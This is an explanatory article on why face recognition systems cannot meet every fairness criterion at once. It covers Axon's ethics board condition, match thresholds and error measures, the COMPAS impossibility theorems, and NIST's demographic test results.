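# Setting deployment thresholds when a system cannot meet every fairness criterion

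## The "performs equally well" condition and how face recognition is measured

Face recognition software compares images of faces and reports which of them probably show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check passports, and police forces to look for suspects. It makes mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others. Organisations that worry about this sometimes adopt a deployment condition, which is a statement that they will not use a system until it meets specified requirements. A common requirement is that the system perform equally well for everyone. But there are several ways to measure performance, and a system can be equal on one of them and far from equal on another. The requirement is not definite until someone chooses the measure, the groups to compare, the test and the permitted gap.

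In 2018 Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside panel to advise it on AI products. In its first report, published in June 2019, the panel concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras (Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board, 2019). Its much-reported minimum condition was that nobody should deploy the technology until it was far more accurate and "performs equally well across races, ethnicities, genders, and other identity groups".

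The board also asked Axon to commit to not developing any face matching products, whether for its cameras or its evidence storage service. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, promised less, saying the company would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" and would keep researching the technology, according to the Agence France-Presse report *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). The Policing Project, the university centre that staffs the board, described the outcome more generously, writing in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* that Axon "agreed to this and other recommendations". Smith had ruled out only selling the technology on body cameras, and only for the time being. In December 2025 Axon began a limited field test with the police in Edmonton, Canada, as Smith announced in *Exploring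 the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025).

Anyone deciding whether a product met the board's condition would need answers to six questions. The report contains partial answers to some of them.

- Which error has to be equal? The board disliked talk of "accuracy" and preferred separate rates for false positives (matching two different people) and false negatives (failing to match two images of one person). It saw disparities in both, and held that tolerance for each depends on the use.
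- Which groups? The condition covers race, ethnicity and gender, then "other identity groups", a list with no end. The board discussed age elsewhere. It did not say whether combinations count, so that Black women, for example, would need a result of their own.
- In what setting? Here the board was clearest. It wanted performance under real conditions on a body camera, and called accuracy claims meaningless unless they come with the lighting, the distance, the viewpoint and the movement of the camera. But it had three quite different uses in mind: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding missing people, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list.
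- How equal? The nearest thing to a number is the phrase "something approaching parity".
- Measured by whom? The board urged Axon to work with independent researchers, but named no tester, no test and no pass mark.
- What follows if a product passes? Only that the board would return to the question of whether face recognition on body cameras can ever be justified. Passing was necessary for use, and the board never called it sufficient.

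The board was declining to endorse a product, and a loose standard is enough for that when the technology falls far short. The standard needs to be more precise when a vendor or a police force claims that its system now qualifies. Judging that claim requires knowing what the system computes.

### From two images to a decision

The software first locates the face in each image. It then uses a neural network to convert each face into a template, a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar templates for photos of the same person and dissimilar templates for photos of different people. The software compares two templates and computes a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the templates are. It reports a match if the score reaches the match threshold.

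Developers choose their own scales for the score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the largest public tests of these algorithms, mentions ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also warns against reading scores as probabilities. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two images show the same person, and a threshold of 0.9 in one product can't be compared with a threshold of 0.9 in another.

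NIST explains that false negatives arise when two photos of one person get a low score, because the person's appearance has changed or because of something in the image. False positives arise mostly because two people have similar faces, and they occur even with pristine photographs. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes an extreme case from a test of Cognitec, the software used to search the Police National Database. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. When the software compared the twins with each other, their scores fell within the range typical of two photos of the same person, so no match threshold could have told them apart without also rejecting many genuine matches.

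A system normally applies one match threshold to everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photo. If photos of different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than photos of different people in another, the same threshold will produce more false positives in the first group.

### One-to-one comparison, live watchlists and searches after an event

In one-to-one comparison, the system checks a claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photo in the passport. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. The FMR depends heavily on which different-person pairs the tester uses. Pairing old men with young women would lower any algorithm's FMR, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports figures from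 pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

A database search compares one image with every image in a collection and returns the best matches. An officer needs a search to identify a driver who has no licence with her and doesn't give her name; if she does give it, a one-to-one comparison with the photo on file is enough. Testers call a search mated if the collection contains an image of the person, and non-mated if it doesn't. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person; NIST usually reports its complement, the miss rate. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone, since any match is then wrong.

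Searching is harder, because a stranger has to get a low score against every face on the list being searched. If each comparison with a stranger has a small chance *f* of a false match, and the comparisons are roughly independent, a search of *N* images has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of returning someone. This is close to *N* × *f* while that product is small, so ten times as many images means about ten times as many false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives an anticipated FPIR at one setting of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the list and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800, with a TPIR of 89% in both cases. A false alert rate is therefore incomplete without the size of the list. A person also has more chances of a false match when the list holds more people of the same sex and ethnicity.

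Police use searches in two main ways. In live use, a camera films people walking past, and the system compares each face with a watchlist and alerts officers when the best score reaches the match threshold. A false alert can lead an officer to stop a passer-by who is not on the list. It can also harm the person on the list whose face was wrongly matched, by recording them as having been there when they were miles away.

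In a search after an event, an investigator submits a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and gets back a ranked list of candidates for officers to review. The people at risk here are those in the database, because any of them may appear on the list and become a suspect. In a third use, which falls between the other two, an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and searches immediately. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) calls this operator-initiated recognition.

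Investigators often search without a match threshold and take the top candidates. Without a threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches, a TPIR of 99.91%. A vendor could honestly advertise that figure, even though every non-mated search would also return a list of candidates, all of them wrong. This illustrates why the board distrusted claims of "99% accuracy".

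### The measures on one set of counts

Suppose a live system films 20,000 people, half from group A and half from group B, and records each person's highest similarity score against the watchlist. The counts below are invented. For simplicity, assume that each person on the watchlist scores highest against their own image.

| Highest similarity score | A, on watchlist | A, not on watchlist | B, on watchlist | B, not on watchlist |
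|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 80 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 to 59 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 57 |
| Below 50 | 10 | 9,865 | 1 | 9,903 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 20 | 9,980 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property being sought, which here is being on the watchlist. It is 1% in group A and 0.2% in group B.

Set the match threshold at 60. The system then recognises 80 of the 100 listed people in group A and 16 of the 20 in group B, a TPIR of 80% in both. Someone who looked only at this measure would conclude that the system performs equally well. The FPIR, however, is 5 in 9,900 for group A and 20 in 9,980 for group B, about four times as high. (Had the table counted pairs of images at a passport gate, the same divisions would give the FMR, and the FNMR would be the 20% of same-person pairs that fell short of 60.)

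Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It is 94% for group A (80 of 85 alerts) and 44% for group B (16 of 36), so most alerts about people in group B identify the wrong person. Part of that gap comes from the extra false alerts in group B. The rest comes from group B's lower base rate, since fewer listed people means fewer correct alerts. Differences in base rates also underlie the impossibility theorems, which show that a system generally cannot be equal across groups on all such measures at once.

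A score is calibrated across groups if a given value corresponds to the same actual frequency in each. In the table, a score between 50 and 59 belongs to a listed person in 10 of 40 cases in group A (25%) and 3 of 60 in group B (5%). The idea comes from risk scores, such as a court's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which are supposed to express probabilities. Similarity scores are not meant to be probabilities, but an officer who sees "57" on a screen may well read it as one.

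### Moving the match threshold

Now lower the match threshold from 60 to 50, so that everyone in the middle row sets off an alert too.

| | A at 60 | B at 60 | A at 50 | B at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPIR | 80% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| FPIR | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.35% | 0.77% |
| Precision | 94% | 44% | 72% | 20% |

The system finds 13 more listed people and raises 87 more false alerts. Changing the threshold cannot improve both figures, because lowering it can only add alerts, whether correct or false, and raising it can only remove them. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better algorithm or better images.

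Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 also changes how the groups compare. At 60, the system recognises listed people equally often in both groups, but at 50 it recognises them more often in group B. The ratio of group B's false alert rate to group A's falls from four to about two, while the difference between the rates grows from 0.15 to 0.42 percentage points. If a condition requires "equal" performance without specifying whether to compare rates by ratio or by difference, the same change can therefore count as a move towards equality or away from it.

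Real systems show the same trade-off. For the Corsight evaluation, the laboratory used 2022 video of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walking repeatedly past live police cameras in London and Cardiff. To measure the TPIR, the testers added the volunteers' photos to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody images. To measure the FPIR, they ran the same footage without the volunteers' photos on the watchlist. At a match threshold of 45, the TPIR was 93.8% and the FPIR was 1.20%. At 55, they were 89.3% and 0.17%. At 63, the TPIR fell to 83.1%, and none of the 48 false alerts seen at 45 remained. The TPIR also varied by place and day. With the threshold held at 55, it ranged from 84% on one July day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus.

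### Settings, conditions and capability thresholds

A match threshold is a setting that a system's operator can usually change, while a deployment condition governs whether anyone may use the system at all. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, some British police forces run live recognition at 0.6, while the Home Office has adopted the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation of 0.64. Forces can lower the threshold without asking a judge. A product might satisfy a deployment condition at 0.64 and fail it at 0.6, so if the condition does not specify the match threshold, an operator can change the setting to one at which the product would fail.

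Deployment conditions can include parity criteria, which require some measure of performance to be equal across groups, and limits, which set a floor or ceiling that every group's result must respect. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that the FPIR in live use should be below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. This is a limit when applied to each group separately. In the invented example at a threshold of 60, group A meets it with 1 in 1,980 and group B misses it with 1 in 499. If group B's rate fell to 1 in 1,100, both groups would meet the limit but there would still be no parity. They would reach parity if group A's rate rose to 1 in 499, but then both would miss the limit.

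Axon's board set a limit when it asked for far greater accuracy, but it gave no number. It also asked for equal performance across groups, which is a parity criterion, without saying which measure should be equal. This cannot mean exact equality because, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, chance alone produces small differences in measured rates even when a system treats two groups identically. Whoever applies the criterion has to decide how much difference to accept.

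Developers of the most advanced AI models use the word "threshold" differently. Many of them publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. In these frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at helping someone build a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. A high score on a test of dangerous ability therefore obliges the developer to take further precautions, whereas face recognition had to score well before the board would even consider its use.

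## Why a system cannot be equal on every measure at once

Usually, no useful system can be equal on every fairness measure at once, however good the engineering. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017 while trying to understand a dispute about a risk score in American courts. An institution that can't decide between measures therefore can't usually avoid the choice by requiring equality on all of them.

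### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

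Northpointe replied that its high-risk label had the same precision for both groups, meaning that about the same share of people with that label in each group went on to reoffend. In a separate rejoinder, Flores and colleagues showed that the score was calibrated, so a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked their competing claims using ProPublica's records of 6,150 Black and white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its precision was about equal for the two groups at any high-risk cutoff of 4 or more. Its error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs. Some critics had complained that ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but the error rates were still unequal at 7. Chouldechova then showed that Northpointe could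 not have equalized them while keeping precision equal.

### How base rates tie precision to error rates

Any system that gives a yes-or-no answer sorts the members of a group into four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property | TP (true positives) | FN (false negatives) |
| Lacks the property | FP (false positives) | TN (true negatives) |

Let N be the number of people in the group. The other quantities are all shares of these counts:

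- *p*, the base rate, is (TP + FN) / N.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is FN / (TP + FN).
- FPR, the false positive rate, is FP / (FP + TN).
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is TP / (TP + FP).

In a watchlist search the FPR is the FPIR, and 1 − FNR is the TPIR.

There are *p* × N people with the property, and the system flags all of them except the share it misses. So TP = (1 − FNR) × *p* × N. By the definition of precision, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Finally, (1 − *p*) × N people lack the property, and dividing FP by that number gives the FPR. Put the three steps together and N cancels:

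FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's identity. It holds for any such table of counts, whether the flags come from software or a person's judgement. If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so any difference in *p* must produce a difference in the FPR.

In the Broward County data, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The first factor, the odds, is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its FPR would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It actually missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio further.

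The identity leaves two ways out. If the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears. It also disappears if precision is 100%, because the middle factor is then zero and so is the FPR, whatever the base rate. People usually describe this second exception as perfect prediction, but that is stricter than the identity requires. A system only has to avoid false positives, and it can go on missing people as long as it misses the same share of each group. (A system whose flags are all wrong also treats the groups equally, with zero precision in each.)

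Something close to this exception occurred in a face recognition test. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of NeoFace, the NEC software that the police in London and South Wales were using. At a match threshold of 0.64 or higher, live recognition raised no false alerts against a list of about 178,000 images. The measured false positive identification rate (FPIR) was therefore zero for every group, and every alert was correct. The software still missed at least 11% of the people it should have recognized, because it missed that many at a threshold of 0.6 and raising the threshold can't recover any. However, a test with a few hundred volunteers can produce no false alerts even when the true rate is slightly above zero, and at any rate above zero, precision again depends on the base rate.

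### A watchlist with equal error rates and unequal precision

At a threshold of 0.6, with 10,000 images on the watchlist, Mansfield reports a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. Suppose these rates hold exactly for two groups, C and D, and a million people from each walk past the camera. The groups differ only in the share of members on the watchlist, which is 1 in 10,000 for group C and 1 in 2,000 for group D.

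| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | 100 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 89 | 445 |
| False alerts | 170 | 170 |
| Precision | 34% | 72% |

A passer-by who is not on the list faces the same risk of a false alert whether they belong to group C or group D. But an alert about someone from group C is probably wrong, while one about someone from group D is probably right. Whether the passer-by's risk or the officer's confidence in an alert should count for more is a moral question.

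If the police want 72% precision for both groups while keeping the TPIR at 89%, false alerts about group C have to fall from 170 to 34. That means an FPIR of 0.0034%, one-fifth of group D's. The factor of five is the ratio between the groups' odds of being on the list. An easier way to equalise precision is to let false alerts about group D rise from 170 to 850. Precision would then be 34% in both groups, which satisfies the parity criterion but helps nobody.

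Greater accuracy narrows the gap. If the FPIR were 0.001% in both groups, with the same TPIR, precision would be about 90% for group C and 98% for group D.

The example assumes that both groups have the same FPIR. But in a face search, unlike a court risk score, the false positive rate also depends on who is on the list, and group D supplies five times as many of the faces as group C. In the extreme case where strangers only ever match within their own group, and every such pair is equally likely to match, precision would be equal but group D's FPIR would be five times group C's. Mansfield avoided this effect by using a list with equal numbers of faces from each demographic category, but police forces have no reason to compile their watchlists that way.

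### Scores that are meant as probabilities

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are supposed to be probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who get a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the property.
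- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal FPR and equal FNR to scores. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

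The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, adding up the scores of everyone in a group gives the number of people in the group who have the property. The average score in the group is therefore *p*. Write *x* for the average score of people who lack the property and *y* for the average score of people who have it. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

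The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With the Broward County base rates, *x* would have to equal both 1.04 × (1 − *y*) and 0.64 × (1 − *y*). That is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means everyone who has the property gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks unaided.

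When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns everyone the base rate as their score. This system meets all three conditions, but a decision-maker learns nothing about any individual from it.

The exception for perfect prediction is also narrower here than in Chouldechova's identity, where having no false positives was enough, because calibration covers low scores as well as high ones. Suppose the watchlist system raised no false alerts but missed 11% of the people on the list. Among the people it let pass, 11 in a million from group C would be on the list, compared with 55 in a million from group D, so "no alert" would mean something slightly different in each group.

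In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that an institution that insists on calibration can still equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or a single weighted sum of the two. These rates are averages over scores, as in the balance conditions. Their method takes a random share of the group with the better predictions and replaces each person's score with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the base rate is the right average for people chosen at random, but the group's errors rise until they match the other group's.

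Pleiss and colleagues proved that, if nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-off group, no other calibrated method makes fewer errors. They were unhappy with their own result. Coin tosses decide whose information the system ignores, one group loses accuracy, and the other gains nothing. They also tried the method on real data:

- In a heart disease dataset it cost little, because the weighted errors for middle-aged and older patients were already about equal.
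- In an income dataset it gave men and women equal false negative rates but widened the gap in false positive rates.
- With COMPAS it failed altogether. The least informative calibrated score gives every white defendant the white base rate. Even that would have left white non-reoffenders with a lower average score than Black non-reoffenders already had.

Kleinberg et al. and Pleiss et al. both showed that the conflict persists even when the conditions need to hold only approximately. A calibrated score can be nearly equal across groups on both kinds of error only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

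### One match threshold for two groups

Unequal base rates don't prevent an institution from achieving equal FPR and equal FNR if it gives up on equal precision and calibration. The FPR is a share of the people who lack the property, and the FNR is a share of those who have it, so neither depends on how many there are of each. Groups C and D, for example, had equal error rates despite their different base rates.

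With one match threshold, the groups have equal FPIRs only if the same share of strangers in each group scores above it, and equal TPIRs only if the same share of listed people in each group does. When the groups' scores are distributed differently, both can still happen at once by luck, but there is no reason to expect it.

The invented counts for groups A and B in the previous section show the problem. At a threshold of 60, the TPIR was 80% in both groups, but there were 5 false alerts about group A and 20 about group B. Giving each group its own threshold can make the FPIRs equal, but the system will then probably miss a larger share of people in group B than in group A. Raising group B's threshold until only 5 false alerts remain also removes any correct alerts with scores between 60 and the new threshold, so group B's TPIR will probably drop below 80%. If group A's threshold is instead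 lowered until it has 20 false alerts, group A's TPIR will probably rise above 80%.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out when separate thresholds for each group are enough to equalise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Each group has a ROC curve, which plots its true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. Choosing a threshold for a group means choosing a point on its curve. Separate thresholds can always equalise one rate, using points at the same height for equal true positive rates or on the same vertical line for equal false positive rates. Equalising both requires a point that lies on both groups' curves. The curves may meet only at the two corners, where the system flags everybody or nobody, or at some other point that no one would want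 to use.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise both rates if the system distinguishes listed people from strangers equally well in both groups. For example, if all scores in one group are ten points higher than in the other, for listed people and strangers alike, the two curves are identical, and a threshold ten points higher for that group equalises both rates. No pair of thresholds can make up for the system distinguishing listed people from strangers less well in one group.

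For the remaining cases, Hardt and colleagues propose randomising. A group gets two thresholds, and the system flags everyone above the upper one, nobody below the lower one, and each person in between with a fixed probability. This lets the system reach points below the group's curve, so it can bring the better-served group down to the level of the worse-served one.

With the same invented counts, suppose an operator leaves group B's settings unchanged, keeps group A's upper threshold at 60, and sets group A's lower threshold at the bottom of the scale. The operator then randomly flags people in group A who score between the two thresholds, at a rate of 15 in 10,000. This adds about 15 false alerts about group A and almost certainly no correct ones. Both groups now have a TPIR of 80% and an FPIR of 0.2%, but no one in group B is better off, and officers may stop 15 more people from group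 A for no reason. Precision remains unequal, at about 80% for group A and 44% for group B.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare how much profit a lender could make under different rules. Here the true positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who do.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
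|---|---|
| One threshold for all four racial groups | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |

Equalizing both rates was so expensive because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as it classified the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. Reliable borrowers in every group also found it slightly harder to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because much of the cost falls on the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data about the groups it predicts badly. That argument is weaker for police cameras, where passers-by bear much of the harm from extra false alerts. Separate thresholds also require information about which group each person belongs to. A lender may have that on file, but a street camera system would have to estimate it from the person's face.

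### Does a tolerance remove the conflict?

A deployment condition does not need to require exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that this makes the impossibility theorems much less of an obstacle in practice. They let the FPR, the FNR and precision each differ between two groups by up to a fixed number of percentage points, then counted the combinations of values that satisfy Chouldechova's identity, excluding those with perfect precision. If no difference is allowed, combinations exist only where the base rates are equal. If differences of up to five points are allowed, there are many combinations as long as the base rates are less than about 20 points apart, and the number is highest when both base rates are near 50%.

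Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets to test, for each prediction task, whether they could select a list of people, with 30% selected wrongly, while keeping all three measures within the tolerance. For predicting employment in New York, this was possible at any list length across four racial categories with base rates between 42% and 50%. For one outcome on Ukraine's school-leaving exam in Ukrainian, it was impossible at every length, although the base rates differed by only a few points, at 4% for female students and 11% for male students. Combining attributes tends to make the measures harder to satisfy together, because the largest difference in base rates among groups defined by both race and sex is at least as large as the largest difference by race or by sex alone.

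This qualifies the theorems only to a limited extent, because the experiment used the true outcomes to select the lists. It shows that an approximately fair selection exists, but not whether anyone could train a model to find it.

The five-point tolerance also means little when the rates are tiny. In the earlier example of groups C and D, giving C an FPIR of 0.0034% equalises precision at 72%. The TPIRs are also equal, and the FPIRs differ by less than 0.02 percentage points, so the system is well within the tolerance on every measure. Yet an innocent person from group D is five times as likely as one from group C to set off a false alert.

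The conflict returns in full when a condition limits the ratios between groups instead of the differences. The odds of being on the list are five times as high in group D as in group C. By Chouldechova's identity, if the TPIRs are equal, the police must either make group D's FPIR five times group C's, give group C five times as many false alerts per correct alert as group D, or divide the factor of five between the two measures. For example, if group D's FPIR is twice group C's, then group C has 2.5 times as many false alerts per correct alert as group D. With equal TPIRs, a system could therefore meet a condition that allows ratios of up to 2.5 on each of these measures, but not one that allows ratios of only up to 2 on each.

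The impossibility theorems apply calibration and equal error rates to the same output, either a score or a decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires calibration of the score and equal error rates for the decision based on it, and shows that a system can often satisfy both, even when base rates differ between groups.

In the watchlist example, suppose the system attaches a probability to each alert: 34% if the person belongs to group C and 72% if the person belongs to group D. These probabilities are calibrated because they match the actual precision in each group. If officers act on anything above 30%, they act on every alert, and the error rates of their decisions are equal across the groups, as in the original example. If they act only above 50%, they ignore every alert about group C, and the error rates are no longer equal. In general,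 for the system's equal error rates to carry over to people's decisions, precision in each group has to reach the cutoff at which they act, and a matching requirement applies to those whom the system does not flag. More informative data make both requirements easier to meet.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and eliminated the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with Pleiss and colleagues' failure with the same tool, because they tried to equalise the average score of people who did not reoffend, while Reich and Vijaykumar equalised the share of those people who ended up above the cutoff. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's result, because precision remains unequal, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. An institution that cares about calibration and error rates can therefore use this method, unless it also needs an alert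 to be equally likely to be correct for every group.

### The limits of any checklist

Each of these theorems concerns a particular combination of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can guarantee fairness, even if the list avoids the known conflicts. If the data for two groups differ at all, a system that passes every criterion on a finite list will still fail some other criterion. This is true even when the base rates are equal.

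The proof treats each criterion as a comparison of one average between the groups, such as the share of people who score above a certain threshold. The groups' data can differ in infinitely many independent ways, and each criterion measures only one of them. The groups can therefore match on any finite set of criteria and still differ in some other way, which a further criterion based on that remaining difference would detect.

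A tester who finds equal error rates at a match threshold of 0.64 still doesn't know whether they are equal at 0.6, and checking 0.6 leaves 0.62 untested. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when scores can take infinitely many values, testing a finite set of thresholds cannot establish that error rates are equal at every threshold.

An infinite list can close such gaps, but it leads back to the older theorems. Matsui Smola and Smola consider lists that guarantee one of three properties:

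- The scores have the same distribution in both groups.
- The scores have the same distribution among people who have the property, and likewise among people who lack it.
- A given score corresponds to the same actual frequency in both groups.

If base rates differ between groups, a score can have two of these properties only if it predicts perfectly or carries no information about the outcome. The first and third cannot both hold even then.

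The theorem guarantees that the system will fail some criterion, but not that the failure matters. Two groups can differ in ways that harm nobody, and the theorem does not separate those differences from harmful ones. It also covers only comparisons between two groups, and leaves out ideas of fairness that concern individuals or causes. Adding criteria helps because it shrinks the largest difference that can remain hidden. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference after the best two criteria was too small to measure, but Matsui Smola and Smola computed those two from the data, and they were not familiar measures such as the false positive rate or precision.

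Matsui Smola and Smola also searched for the most informative rule with exactly equal error rates, using ten random splits each of COMPAS and two income datasets. In all 30 cases, that rule was only as informative as the best threshold rule for the group that was harder to predict, which is the levelling down that Hardt and colleagues had described. Matsui Smola and Smola advise designers to choose criteria to suit the setting, and suggest that courts may have most reason to equalise error rates and employers to select the same share of each group.

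## How large the gaps are in the NIST tests

The impossibility theorems imply that a useful system will usually be unequal on some measure, but they don't establish how large the gap will be. The main public source of figures is NIST's testing programme, in which developers submit face recognition software and NIST runs it on photographs from government records.

Developers from any country can take part for free. Most are companies, with a few universities. One round of the one-to-one test included first entries from Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Neurotechnology, a regular participant, explains that developers can submit algorithms for one-to-one comparison every three months, and that NIST's summary table lists one algorithm per developer, 451 in all. Singal (2026)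 reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that in October 2026 NIST began to require newcomers to the database-search test to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison first.

The photographs include police mugshots, visa and immigration application photos, and pictures taken at border crossings. NIST does not give them to developers, because developers could then train their software on them, and a good result would no longer show how the software performs on faces that were not in its training data. NIST also treats each submission as a black box, which protects the developer's trade secrets. Patrick Grother, who has co-written many of the test reports, stresses that the tests are neither a certification nor a procurement process (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*), although some laws cite their results.

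Until July 2023 the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST then split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers software that identifies people in images, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as estimating age or detecting doctored photos. Older results are still published under the name FRVT.

### The 2019 study

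In December 2019, NIST published its first large study of differences between groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), as Interagency Report 8280. Much of the argument about biased face recognition at the time rested on two studies that had tested a different kind of software, which guesses a person's gender. That software had done badly on Black women, and NIST set out to measure whether face recognition had similar problems.

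NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Many of the algorithms were prototypes, so the results may not describe products on sale. The mugshots were labeled with each person's race. The other photographs were labeled only with country of birth, so NIST used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration and treated country of birth as a rough proxy for race.

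NIST also balanced the groups in some of the database searches. NIST's *Annex 16* (2019) describes a database of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40. For each group, NIST searched it with photos of 100,000 men who were in the database and 100,000 who weren't. With equal numbers in the database, a gap in false positives can't arise just because one group has more faces to match.

The gaps in false positives were far larger than the gaps in false negatives. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

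In the good-quality application photos, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. In the American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, though sex mattered less than race. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

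False negatives followed a different pattern, which depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, Asians and American Indians had the highest rates, while white people and African Americans had the lowest. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates, especially older people. African Americans in the mugshot tests therefore had elevated false positive rates but some of the lowest false negative rates, so anyone who looked only at false negatives would have concluded that the software worked well for them.

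Grother and colleagues complained that most reports covered only false negatives. Many academic studies also compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, although real systems use a fixed match threshold. If a researcher adjusts the threshold until each group has the same false positive rate, the results no longer show the largest gap, which is in false positives, and the false negative rates don't describe any system in use.

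The general pattern had exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate database-search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Large gaps were common in 2019, but these exceptions show that they were avoidable.

### Why error rates differ between groups

NIST attributes many false negatives to poor photos. Bad lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin. If the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or very short person, it captures the face at an angle. Both problems lower the similarity score between two photos of the same person, and whoever installs the camera can partly control both.

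The gaps in false positives arise because the algorithms give pairs of strangers from some groups higher similarity scores than pairs from others, which photography does not explain. NIST suggests that this can happen when the training images include too few people from a group, and notes that developers have not trained algorithms to equalise false positive rates. Some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which fits the training-data explanation and is evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. The training-data explanation remains unproven because the developers' training data are not public.

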